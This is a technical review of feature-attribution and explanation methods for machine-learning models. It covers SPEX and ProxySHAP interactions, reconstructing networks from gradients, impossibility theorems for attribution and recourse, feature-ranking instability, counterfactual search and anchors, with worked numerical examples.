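SPEX queries the model on a structured set of masks, chosen so that the coefficients add up in a few hundred groups. When few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient. SPEX identifies the features involved in that coefficient by flipping features' switches in every mask and querying again. Flipping one feature's switch changes the coefficient's sign if the feature belongs to the coefficient's set T, and leaves it the same otherwise. Testing 1,000 features one at a time would take 1,000 rounds of queries, but SPEX flips many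 switches at once, in patterns from an error-correcting code, and needs about 55. The code can identify interactions of up to five features, though it tolerates less noise as the interactions get larger. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient it has found, which may leave another large one alone in its group, and repeats the search.

Kang and colleagues tested the resulting formulas on 10,000 new random masks per input. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that a formula predicts, for a small language model that classified film reviews.

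| Words in the review | Queries | R², SPEX | R², LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 256–511 | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

As texts get longer, the number of queries grows slowly, but accuracy falls. For the longest reviews, nearly 30% of the variation remains unexplained. On questions about paragraphs of 512 to 1,023 words, SPEX reached an R² of only 0.55, against 0.46 for LIME. The test masks also delete about half the words, so R² measures how well a formula predicts the model's responses to badly damaged text.

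Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, answered it wrongly 92.1% of the time. In the SPEX analysis, both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that the model had overlearned the usual puzzle, but doesn't prove it. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that SPEX has been tried on only a handful of datasets and does not show how to improve a model's reasoning.

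*ProxySPEX* reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth of the queries by also assuming that if three features interact strongly, some of the pairs and single features among them usually have large coefficients too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one feature from an important interaction were also important. The program fits boosted decision trees, which learn such hierarchies well because they split on one feature at a time and each split must noticeably improve the fit. About 200 coefficients extracted from the trees matched the accuracy of the full set. However, the trees did poorly in simulations with ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones.

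*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improved the extraction step. Its method, ProxySHAP, computes interaction scores from the fitted trees exactly and much faster, so the trees can be deeper. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude, and it also worked with more than 1,000 features. Many of the explained models were boosted trees, but ProxySHAP also outperformed ProxySPEX on language models and image networks.

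ProxySHAP can also correct for the difference between the trees and the model by estimating the interactions in that difference. The corrected scores would be exact if every mask were queried, but with fewer queries the correction may add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is far larger than d^(k−1) for interactions of k features. With 1,000 features, the second condition requires far more than 1,000 queries for pairs and a million for triples.

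All these methods depend on a small number of interactions being enough to approximate the model's output. According to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), this is guaranteed if the network does not rely on interactions among very many features and its average output does not drop too sharply as more of the input is masked. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced language models' outputs on all masked inputs. For ten features, 5% is about 50 interactions, but for 30 it would be more than 50 million. A small percentage on short inputs is therefore weaker support for SPEX than a small number on long inputs, such as the roughly 80 terms in its formulas for the longest reviews.

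The assumption fails completely for some functions. For example, if a model responds only when 20 particular words are all present, its response is spread over about a million coefficients of equal size.

### Recovering the whole function

Some models give away everything. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that an explainer with outputs and input gradients can exactly recover a network with one hidden layer of h ReLUs,

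f(x) = w1 · max(a1 · x, 0) + … + wh · max(ah · x, 0),

where each aᵢ is a vector of d weights. The vectors must be linearly independent, so the network cannot have more hidden units than input features. With probability 1 − δ, the number of queries is at most proportional to h · log(h/δ), whatever the number of features, and the algorithm reports when it fails. The recovered network has the same output as the original for every input, including inputs far from those queried.

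The proof uses the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. Each hidden unit switches on or off at a plane in the input space, and the gradient is constant between these planes. Crossing the plane of unit i changes the gradient by wᵢaᵢ or −wᵢaᵢ, which gives the unit's weights up to a sign. A random line crosses each plane once, so the algorithm uses binary search along the line to find where the gradient changes, then subtracts the gradients on either side of each change.

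In the earlier example, max(x1, 0) + max(x2, 0), the gradient along the line (t, t − 1) is (0, 0) until t = 0, then (1, 0) until t = 1, and then (1, 1). The two jumps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), one for each hidden unit. A jump of (1, 0) could also come from max(−x1, 0), which switches off where max(x1, 0) switches on. The output value at (−1, −1) rules this out, because it is 0 and max(−x1, 0) would have contributed 1. In general, the algorithm finds all the signs by solving 2h linear equations.

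Recovering the model takes fewer queries with gradients because each gradient contains d numbers. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. A query that returns an output and a gradient gives 785 numbers, so at least about 100 queries are needed to determine all the weights. A query that returns only an output gives one number, so the minimum rises to about 78,500. Milli and colleagues show that their algorithm also works with outputs only, by estimating the gradients, using a number of queries proportional to d · h · log(h/δ).

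The theorem assumes exact readings, but rounding can make a small jump undetectable and noise can be mistaken for a jump. For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the observed gradients. On handwritten digits and small photographs, this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than matching outputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the copy agrees with the original everywhere.

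Deeper networks are harder to recover because their boundaries bend. A unit in the second hidden layer receives the outputs of the first, so its boundary changes direction wherever it meets a first-layer boundary. The jump in the gradient across the second-layer boundary depends on the weights of both layers, combined differently in each patch, so one jump no longer identifies one row of weights. A line may also cross the same unit's boundary several times or miss it entirely, and the number of patches can grow exponentially with depth. Milli and colleagues left open whether networks with even one more layer could be recovered. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov showed in 2020 that an attacker can recover some small deeper networks by tracing these bends, but their attack needs very precise outputs and many more queries.

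## Which questions can an attribution not answer?

We can answer any question about the model's outputs from a recovered function. An attribution keeps only one number per feature, and very different functions can have the same attribution. The table shows three models with a single feature x, all with baseline 0 and input 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 | Output at 0.9 |
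|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.08 |

With one feature, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0), so Integrated Gradients (IG) and Shapley values both give 1 in every row. To get a higher output, someone should raise x slightly in the first model and lower it slightly in the third. In the second, any change lowers the output. The score of 1 is correct for all three models, because x raised the output by 1 from the baseline, but it does not show whether to raise x, lower it or leave it alone.

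All three models have the form x + a · x(1 − x), with a = 0, 1 and 2. The slope at 1 is 1 − a, so we can make it as negative as we like by increasing a, while the attribution stays at 1.

### Testing a hypothesis with an attribution

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem that generalizes this kind of example. They consider a user who wants to know how the model behaves when feature j changes by at most δ from its value in x. A user seeking recourse asks whether the output rises or falls with the feature. A user checking for spurious features, such as a watermark in a photograph, asks whether the output varies with the feature at all.

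The user wants to test a null hypothesis about the model, for example that it is flat in feature j near x, using only the attribution. A test maps the attribution to a probability of rejecting the hypothesis. Its specificity is the lowest probability of not rejecting across models in the class for which the hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting across those for which it is false. A perfect test has 1 for both. A test that ignores the attribution and rejects with probability p has specificity 1 − p and sensitivity p, which sum to 1.

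The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and a mild form of linearity: if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. IG and Shapley values satisfy both. There are two further assumptions. The class of models must be able to represent piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks can, and the baseline must have some chance of lying more than δ away from x in feature j. Then every test satisfies

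specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no test can guarantee a better result than the coin.

The proof uses a sum of single-feature functions, for which the two properties fix the score of feature j at fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the mean of fⱼ over the baseline. Given any behaviour of fⱼ within δ of xⱼ and any target score, the proof adds to fⱼ a piecewise linear bump that is zero within δ of xⱼ. Making the bump taller or deeper changes the mean over the baseline without changing the model near x, so one particular height gives exactly the target score. A model that is flat near x and one that is steep there can therefore have the same attribution. A test that uses only the attribution must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

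The assumption about the baseline is necessary. If the user of the three models above asked about all x between 0 and 2, the range would include the baseline, and the score of 1 would prove that the output is not flat over that range.

The theorem does not rule out using the plain gradient for very small changes, because the gradient does not satisfy completeness and nothing far from x affects it. A slope of −1 shows that the output rises if x falls by a small enough amount, but how small depends on the model. In the third model, lowering x from 1 raises the output until x = 0.75, and by x = 0.5 the gain has disappeared. For any fixed δ, there is a model whose output starts to fall again before x has dropped by δ, so the gradient gives no guarantee over a fixed distance either.

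The problem arises even with simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong. For example, every model in the family x + a · x(1 − x) has the score 1, but if a is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, a quarter of the models have a negative slope at 1.

### Does the worst case occur in practice?

We can conclude little about a particular trained network from the theorem alone. It shows that every test fails on some model in the class, but a test may fail only on models that nobody would ever train. The bump in the proof, for example, is there only to produce the right score.

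Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, such as a wine quality dataset and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and computed SHAP and IG scores for various features. They compared the scores with how the networks behaved, for both the recourse question and the spurious-feature question. For both methods, the combination of sensitivity and specificity was close to that of random guessing. Some tests were more than 50% accurate, but this is misleading when one answer is more common. If the output rises with a feature in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "rises" is right 80% of the time without looking at the attribution.

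Bilodeau and colleagues also show that querying the model directly can answer both questions if its output cannot change too fast.

These experiments give good reason to think the theorem matters in practice. But they test two questions about local behaviour, while a complete attribution, by definition, divides the difference in output from the baseline among the input features. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that IG exposed a real flaw in a chemistry network, and the theorem does not contradict this.

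### What the user has to know about the model

Later work examines what a user must already know about a model for an attribution to be useful. For a single feature, it is enough to know a limit on the curvature. If the second derivative is at most M in absolute value, then by Taylor's theorem the slope at an input of 1 is within M/2 of the attribution. The third model in the table has M = 4, so an attribution of 1 allows any slope from −1 to 3, and the model's actual slope is −1. If the user knew that M was below 2, an attribution of 1 would guarantee a positive slope.

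Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a version for many features. Their result covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity and gives a score of zero to features with no effect. For smooth models, the method's scores equal the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is at most a multiple of M and the number of features, provided that a small change in the model's outputs also causes only a small change in the scores.

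Shapley values with a fixed baseline meet that condition, but IG does not. Adding 0.001 · sin(1000(x1 − x2)) to a model never changes its output by more than 0.001, but it raises the IG score of x1 by 1 and lowers that of x2 by 1 at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). A limit on curvature still helps for IG, because it directly limits how far the gradients along the path can differ from the gradient at the input.

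Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. In one method they build, each feature's score is the height of its partial dependence curve. This method again gives x the same score for all three models in the table: 1, the model's output. Dropping completeness is therefore not enough to reveal the slope's direction.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues treat the same issue more generally in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). The user starts with a class of models that might be in use. The prediction at x rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it also reduces the possible predictions at other inputs. More precisely, on a random sample of inputs, there must be a positive chance that the remaining models can produce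 fewer combinations of decisions than were possible before the user saw the explanation.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with low gradients and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of small depth |
| Anchor (a rule that holds for most inputs it covers) | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of small depth |
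| Counterfactual (an input with a different decision) | All differentiable functions | Functions whose output changes at a limited rate |

The result for gradients is consistent with the exception for very small changes because, without a limit on curvature, a gradient describes a neighbourhood of unknown size. It is therefore compatible with any prediction at any other given input. The result for counterfactuals can apply only when the counterfactual is not guaranteed to be the nearest one. A guaranteed nearest counterfactual at distance r would show that every input closer than r gets the original decision. In practice, explainers usually find counterfactuals by heuristic search, which offers no such guarantee.

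The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so providing more of them does not solve the problem. Günther and colleagues suggest providing information about the model's stability alongside the explanation. For example, a lender could publish a limit on how fast its score changes as the inputs change. An applicant who can only query the model would have to trust that limit, because a finite number of queries cannot rule out a steeper slope somewhere between the queried points.

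Whether an attribution is useful also depends on the task. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from a language model's activations. It compared the features' attribution scores with the effects of changing the features directly. Most of the associations were not statistically significant after correction, and attribution methods that agreed with each other did not necessarily agree with the measured effects. The scores detected inserted sentiment well above chance, but they could not locate deletions.

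### Why no single attribution can always offer recourse

An applicant refused by a model needs to know which features to change and in which direction. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no attribution method can always provide such a direction and also vary continuously with the input. This holds even if the explainer knows the whole function, because the problem comes from requiring a single list of scores as the answer.

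In this set-up, a person can change the input by at most a distance δ and wants a sufficient improvement, such as a score increase of at least τ. A method is recourse sensitive if its attribution points towards a change that achieves this whenever such a change exists. This requirement is lenient because the attribution can have any length and point in any successful direction, and it can be anything if no change is sufficient. Continuity expresses the idea that similar people should get similar explanations.

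The conflict occurs even for f(x) = x². Suppose a person can change x by at most 1 and needs the output to rise by at least 0.5. Decreasing x can achieve this for anyone at x ≤ 0.25, and increasing x can achieve it for anyone at x ≥ −0.25. A recourse-sensitive attribution must therefore be negative for x < −0.25 and positive for x > 0.25, because only one direction works in each of those regions. If the attribution is continuous, it must be zero somewhere between them. A person at that point gets no direction from the attribution, even though either direction would work.

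SmoothGrad is a direct example of this failure, since it gives 2x for this function, which is 0 at x = 0. For any measure of improvement that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, the full theorem gives a way to construct a continuous function with the same kind of overlap. The only requirement is that the measure allows some change to be sufficient when making no change is not. With several features, the construction places the function along a line in the input space.

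Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a website that accepts portrait photographs only if they have enough contrast, measured as the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. If the two are equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would increase the contrast. But the gradient is zero for every pixel, and so are the scores from SmoothGrad and IG. The maps from LIME and SHAP were also flat and did not show what to change.

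Fokkema and colleagues argue that if one property must be dropped, it should be continuity, because the purpose of the attribution is to provide recourse. One that points to the nearest acceptable input always provides recourse, but it changes abruptly wherever two acceptable inputs are tied for nearest. Such points may be rare, but many people can be close to one, and those with similar inputs on either side of it get very different advice. The advice is valid for both, so the harm is that their treatment appears arbitrary.

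There is no conflict when the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only acceptable inputs. The nearest acceptable input is then always unique and moves continuously with x. The lender's rule 3x1 − 2x2 + 1 has such a set, and the arrow points in the direction (3, −2) for every refused applicant.

For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of attributions. For x², the set would contain "left" below −0.25, both directions from −0.25 to 0.25, and "right" above 0.25. The set gains or loses only one option at each of those two points, so people with nearly equal inputs always have an option in common. With many features the set can be infinite, so an explainer would have to choose which options to show. For example, if the acceptable inputs are those outside a circle, someone at its centre can move in any direction.

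A set can also be empty when no recourse exists, which a single attribution cannot show. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that SHAP and LIME explanations for lending decisions can highlight features that offer no recourse. In an example with credit data, 22.2% of the people the model refused could not have reversed the prediction through any change available to them. The definition of recourse sensitivity allows any attribution in such cases, but the applicant could not tell it from useful advice.

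### Completeness and local weights

Another conflict arises when a user wants the scores both to add up to the output difference and to show the weights that apply near the input. In a piecewise linear model, the weights are the same throughout a patch, but the output usually changes from point to point. Scores that depend only on the patch have the same sum for every input in it, so their sum cannot match the changing output.

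Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call the requirement that scores depend only on the patch's weights and constant "weak dependence". They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both features are at most 1, 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives:

| Input | Gradient | IG scores | Output |
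|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | 6 |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | 8 |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) | 16 |

The weights are the same for all three inputs, but IG ranks x2 first at (1.5, 1.5) and x1 first at (4, 4). A user should expect this change from a comparison with (0, 0), although Srinivas and Fleuret call it counter-intuitive. On the first part of every path, x2 has the larger weight, and that part makes up two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) but only a quarter of the path to (4, 4).

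Their result also holds for a broader notion of completeness, in which the user can calculate the output from the scores and the input by some formula, not necessarily a sum. Their explanation is that a linear function of d features has d + 1 parameters (d weights and a constant), while an attribution has only d numbers. Strictly, this assumes that the scores are ordinary readable quantities, since interleaving the digits of two numbers would store both in a single score.

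In a piecewise linear model, the missing number is the constant of the current patch, f(x) − ∇f(x) · x, which requires only the output and the gradient. For the saturating example at (1, 1), the gradient is (0, 0) and the constant is 1, which together describe the flat patch exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret divide the constant among the network's bias terms, the fixed numbers that its units add to their inputs. This gives a more detailed account but requires access to the network's internals.

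### Equally good models can rank features differently

So far the model has been fixed, but scientists and auditors often want a ranking of features that would still hold if someone trained the model again. Correlated features make this difficult, because models such as f = x1 and g = x2 are equally accurate when x1 and x2 are always equal in the data.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May, prove that no ranking can suit all such models. They rank features by a measure of importance for the model as a whole, such as the average size of a feature's Shapley values over a dataset, and define three requirements:

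- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- Complete: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

"Complete" here is unrelated to the completeness property, which means that scores add up. IG and Shapley values have that property and are also linear, which is why the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to them. The paper wrongly summarises that theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

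The proof assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property: for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model in the class gives j a higher importance than k, and another gives k a higher importance than j. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must place one of the two features higher, say j. Because it is stable, it must place j higher for every model, including one that gives k a higher importance. But a ranking faithful to that model must place k higher, which is a contradiction.

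The proof is valid, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it with the proof checker Lean, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Correlation matters only because it makes opposite rankings likely among equally good models. They argue that if the data and the training procedure treat two correlated features alike, each will rank higher half the time. They acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal.

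But real features are rarely interchangeable. If debt predicts default slightly better than a correlated feature does, most training runs may rank debt first. The figure of one half also averages over both new datasets and new random seeds. On a single dataset, chance differences may favour the same feature in every run.

The evidence suggests that instability is common, but that rankings are often more stable than random ordering would be. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In simulations with correlated features, the order of a pair of features changed between models 16% to 19% of the time. *Signal or noise?* examined networks that classify electrocardiograms and found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of models trained with different random seeds. The networks were all accurate, but accurate networks can compute different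 functions, so the result does not violate implementation invariance. Because the maps vary this much, a map from one network is weak evidence about which part of a heartbeat matters medically.

The proposed remedy, called DASH, trains M models with different random seeds and averages each feature's importance over them. Interchangeable features then end up with nearly equal averages, and a statistical test decides whether to report a tie. The method gives up completeness to gain stability. For a 5% risk of putting two features in the wrong order, the required number of models is about

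M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²,

where Δ is the average difference between the two importances and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. When Δ is 0.15σ, as for two tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset, this gives 120 models.

With 25 models, the rate of reversals was 3% to 4% in the paper's simulations and still 29.8% for the two tumour measurements. The paper's summary nevertheless recommends at least 25 models and says that this brings the rate below 1%.

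Averaging attributions over retrained models also changes the question from how one model behaves to what training tends to produce. For the models f = x1 and g = x2, the average gives the features equal scores, which is wrong for each model. Someone refused because of f's output needs an explanation of f, and the scores (1, 0) are correct for f even if retraining would change them. Computing the average also requires access to the training data and procedure.

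### What the whole function leaves open

Suppose an explainer knew a model's output for every possible input. All the gradients and attributions in this report would follow, and so would the best route to a different decision. The computation inside the model would still be unknown. Consider two small networks:

max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) and max(x + 5, 0) − max(−x − 5, 0) − 5.

Both networks return x for every input x, so no query or input gradient can distinguish them. At x = 1, the hidden units have the values 1 and 0 in the first network and 6 and 0 in the second. Srinivas and Fleuret's method distinguishes the networks because it credits 5 and −5 to bias terms in the second and nothing to bias terms in the first. It therefore violates implementation invariance. Even an exact reconstruction of a shallow network's function shows only how the model could work, and identifying its actual weights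 requires further assumptions about its design.

A regulator may need to know what a network computes as well as what affects its output. For example, a lender's network might estimate each applicant's sex from the other features and then cancel the estimate before it reaches the output. A regulator who queried the network would correctly find that the estimate has no effect on decisions, but would not learn that the network computes it or that a little further training could make decisions depend on it.

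The function also does not show how the model was made. The lender could have fitted the rule 3x1 − 2x2 + 1 to ten years of repayments, copied it from a competitor, or made it up, and its outputs and gradients would be the same in each case. An attribution can show that debt lowered an applicant's score by 2, but not which past loans led to the weight of −2, or whether another sample of loans would have led to −1. Answering those questions requires the training data and, often, further training runs.

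A model's use of a feature also does not show that the feature is related to the outcome in the world. Suppose a model estimates the weight of goods in a container by subtracting the weight of the empty container, x2, from the total weight, x1. If the weight of the goods is unrelated to the weight of the container, x2 alone does not help predict the weight of the goods, but the model needs it to correct x1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

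*Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many methods that give suppressors nonzero scores, including gradients, LIME, IG and both marginal and conditional SHAP. The paper treats this as a defect because a suppressor has no statistical association with the target. However, a nonzero score for x2 is correct as an explanation of the model, since changing x2 changes the output. It would be wrong to conclude from that score that heavier containers tend to hold lighter goods.

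An attribution also cannot establish whether a feature causes the outcome the model predicts. The lender's rule lowers the score by 2 for each unit of debt, whether debt leads people to default or job losses lead to both debt and default. Paying off the debt raises the applicant's score in either case, but it makes default less likely only if the debt was one of the causes of default.

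## Can the question be put to the model directly?

An explainer can find out whether a score rises with income, or whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, by running the model on inputs chosen for that purpose, since these are questions about the model's outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues produced the reference answers for their experiments this way. They set one feature to 20 evenly spaced values around its actual value and compared the average output in the upper half with the average in the lower half. With ten features, this takes 200 queries per input. The SHAP scores, which did poorly when compared with these reference answers, took about 50,000 model outputs per input on tabular data.

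### Does the output react to this feature?

For the watermark question, Bilodeau and colleagues also prove how many queries are enough. The explainer wants to know whether the output stays the same whenever the feature rises by up to δ, or changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. The test queries the model at n random points in the range and reports a reaction if any output differs from f(x), so it never reports a reaction that does not exist. Suppose k features may change together, and the output can change by at most L times the largest change in any of them. The test then finds a real reaction with probability

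1 − [1 − (2ε / (Lδ))^k]^n.

Because of the limit L, the output cannot react at only a single point. If it differs from f(x) by ε at some point, it also differs from f(x) everywhere within a distance of ε/L. For each feature, this neighbourhood covers a fraction 2ε/(Lδ) of the range.

If a feature may rise by 5% (δ = 0.05), the reaction is a 1% change in the output (ε = 0.01), and the output changes no faster than the input (L = 1), each query has a 0.4 chance of landing in the neighbourhood. Five queries all miss with probability 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08, so they find the reaction with probability of about 0.92.

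The formula assumes that the whole neighbourhood lies inside the range. If the output is flat until 0.04 and reaches its 1% change only at 0.05, half the neighbourhood lies outside, and five queries find the reaction with probability 0.67. Three evenly spaced queries, at 0.009, 0.026 and 0.043, always reveal the reaction because every point in the range is less than 0.01 from one of them. The table extends the example to several features that change together.

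| Features | Random queries for 90%, reaction well inside the range | Random queries for 90%, reaction in a far corner | Grid that always finds the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 9 |
| 5 | 224 | about 7,200 | 243 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22 million | 59,049 |

Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000 queries for ten features, for which their formula yields a success probability of 0.88. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, because each extra feature reduces the neighbourhood's share of the space to 0.4 times what it was. They also prove that choosing queries more cleverly cannot avoid exponential growth. By their lower bound, any method in this example needs more than 900 queries to find the model's reaction to ten features with 90% probability. Gradients do not help in the worst case, because the model can be flat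 outside one small cell.

Testing the ten features one at a time would take only 30 queries, but would miss joint effects. In the product example x1 · x2² at (0, 0), changing either feature alone has no effect.

One changed output proves that the model reacts, without any assumption about smoothness, but the strength of a negative result depends on L. If the output could change ten times as fast as the input, five random queries would find the reaction with probability 0.18 instead of 0.92. A decision tree has no finite L because its output jumps, so a negative result guarantees nothing about the points between the queries.

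### What change would alter the decision?

A refused applicant may want to know the smallest change that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people this information instead of an account of the model's workings. They look for a changed input z, called a counterfactual, that minimises

λ · [f(z) − y]² + d(x, z),

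where y is the desired output and d(x, z) measures the size of the change. They use the gradient methods that normally train neural networks, but keep the weights fixed and move the input. They then increase λ and repeat until the output is close enough to y.

The lender's refused applicant at (0, 1) needed an income above 1/3. If the target is a score of 0, the approval boundary, and d is the sum of the absolute changes, then with λ = 1 the best z has an income of 0.28 and a score of −0.17. With λ = 10, the income is 0.33 and the score is −0.02. As λ grows, the income approaches 1/3, with debt unchanged.

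The distance measure determines which change counts as smallest. A sum of absolute changes favours altering few features, which makes the result easier to explain. Here it selects raising income alone, because lowering debt alone would require a larger change, of 1/2. A sum of squared changes would alter both features, raising income by 0.23 and lowering debt by 0.15. Wachter and colleagues divide each absolute change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the data. If debts varied twice as much as incomes, this distance would select lowering debt instead.

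Gradient descent can stop at a local optimum. Wachter and colleagues therefore repeat the search from random starting points, keep the best result, and offer the others as alternatives. These alternatives may help an applicant who cannot earn more but can repay a debt.

### Searching with outputs alone

Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, run a similar search using only the model's class probabilities. They replace the squared error with a penalty that falls to zero once another class's probability exceeds the original's by a chosen margin, and they estimate the gradient by testing random directions. With 50 directions per step and 100 steps, one search takes about 5,000 queries. For features without a natural order, such as job category, they order the values by frequency and round to the nearest actual value before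 each query.

They tested the method on decision trees and forests of 100 trees, using five datasets. Every counterfactual it returned changed the predicted class. When they used LIME's scores to decide which features to reset to typical values, the class changed in 9% to 49% of cases. The comparison favours their method because it selects only changes that work, while LIME was not designed to find them.

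One of the datasets had 4,869 features. For a linear function with that many features, a gradient estimated from 50 random directions has a squared error nearly 100 times the gradient's squared length. The method could still return valid counterfactuals because a single query is enough to check that a change works, however the explainer found it. Poor gradient estimates can make the change larger than necessary, and the output doesn't show whether a smaller one exists.

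The method also requires each feature to end up at least as far from its typical value as it was before. An applicant with above-median debt would therefore never learn that reducing it to the median would be enough.

Finding the nearest counterfactual with certainty is much harder. An explainer can try all changes to one feature, then all changes to two, and so on. With 1,000 yes-or-no features and a nearest counterfactual that changes three of them, this can take about 166 million queries. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) present an algorithm that needs fewer queries in *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals*. It works for monotone models, in which raising a given feature can move the decision in only one direction. If the model has d features, at most S of them can each reverse the decision alone at any input, and the nearest counterfactual changes Δ features, the algorithm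 needs S^O(Δ) · log d queries. They prove that this is close to the best possible.

The simplest case shows where the logarithm comes from. If a decision depends on one unknown feature out of 1,000, changing half of them at once shows which half contains it, and repeating this on the remaining candidates identifies it in ten queries. Changing one feature at a time can take 1,000 queries. The general result is theoretical, and the constants hidden in the exponent could make the algorithm slow in practice.

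### When a counterfactual is useless

The same mathematics produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost imperceptibly to make a classifier misclassify them. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and each pixel has a weight of 0.1 in a linear score. Raising every pixel by 0.001 raises the score by 1, and nobody would notice the difference. Getting the same rise from a single pixel would mean increasing its value by 10, which is impossible. A search that minimises the sum of squared changes therefore returns the imperceptible change to every pixel.

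This correctly answers the mathematical question and is useful for testing whether the classifier can be fooled, but it gives a person who wants to understand the classification nothing to act on. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such images lie just outside the space of real ones, and conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close to the original.

Impossible results also occur with three features. Their network predicted law students' grades from race, previous grades and an entrance exam, with race recorded as 0 for white and 1 for black. In the first search, some counterfactuals had a race of 0.3 or −1. The researchers then ran separate searches with race fixed at 0 and at 1, and kept the closer result. One counterfactual now raised a student's previous grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. After they weighted the distances by how much each feature varied, the previous grades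 stayed the same and the exam scores were plausible.

Two of the five example students were black, and the final counterfactuals for both changed their race to white and raised their exam scores. The change of race is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race is irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the output.

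A counterfactual's usefulness therefore depends on its purpose. To advise an applicant, an explainer has to exclude features that the applicant cannot change and combinations that do not occur. A margin is also sensible, because an income of 1/3 only brings the lender's applicant to the boundary. A target score of 0.3 requires an income of 0.43 and allows for small errors in the data.

Wachter and colleagues treat features as independent, so their method doesn't predict what else would change if the applicant took a better-paid job. A counterfactual may also alter a suppressor, such as the weight of the empty container, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists counterfactuals among the methods that do this.

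### Which features are enough to hold the decision?

An explainer can also look for features that keep the decision the same while everything else varies. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) expresses these features as a rule that the input being explained satisfies. The rule's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying it that get the same decision as the original. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy it. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least the chosen threshold, usually 0.95 in the paper.

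Suppose incomes and debts are independent and uniform between 0 and 2. The lender then approves 81% of applicants. For the applicant at (1, 1), the rule "income of at least 1" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2. The rule "debt of at most 1" has the same coverage and a precision of 0.96, so it is also an anchor, although the lender refuses one in 24 of the people who meet it.

An anchor's precision depends on the population of inputs. If incomes ranged only from 0 to 0.5, the precision of the debt rule would fall to 0.83 even if the lender's rule stayed the same. A report of an anchor should therefore describe the altered inputs used to estimate its precision.

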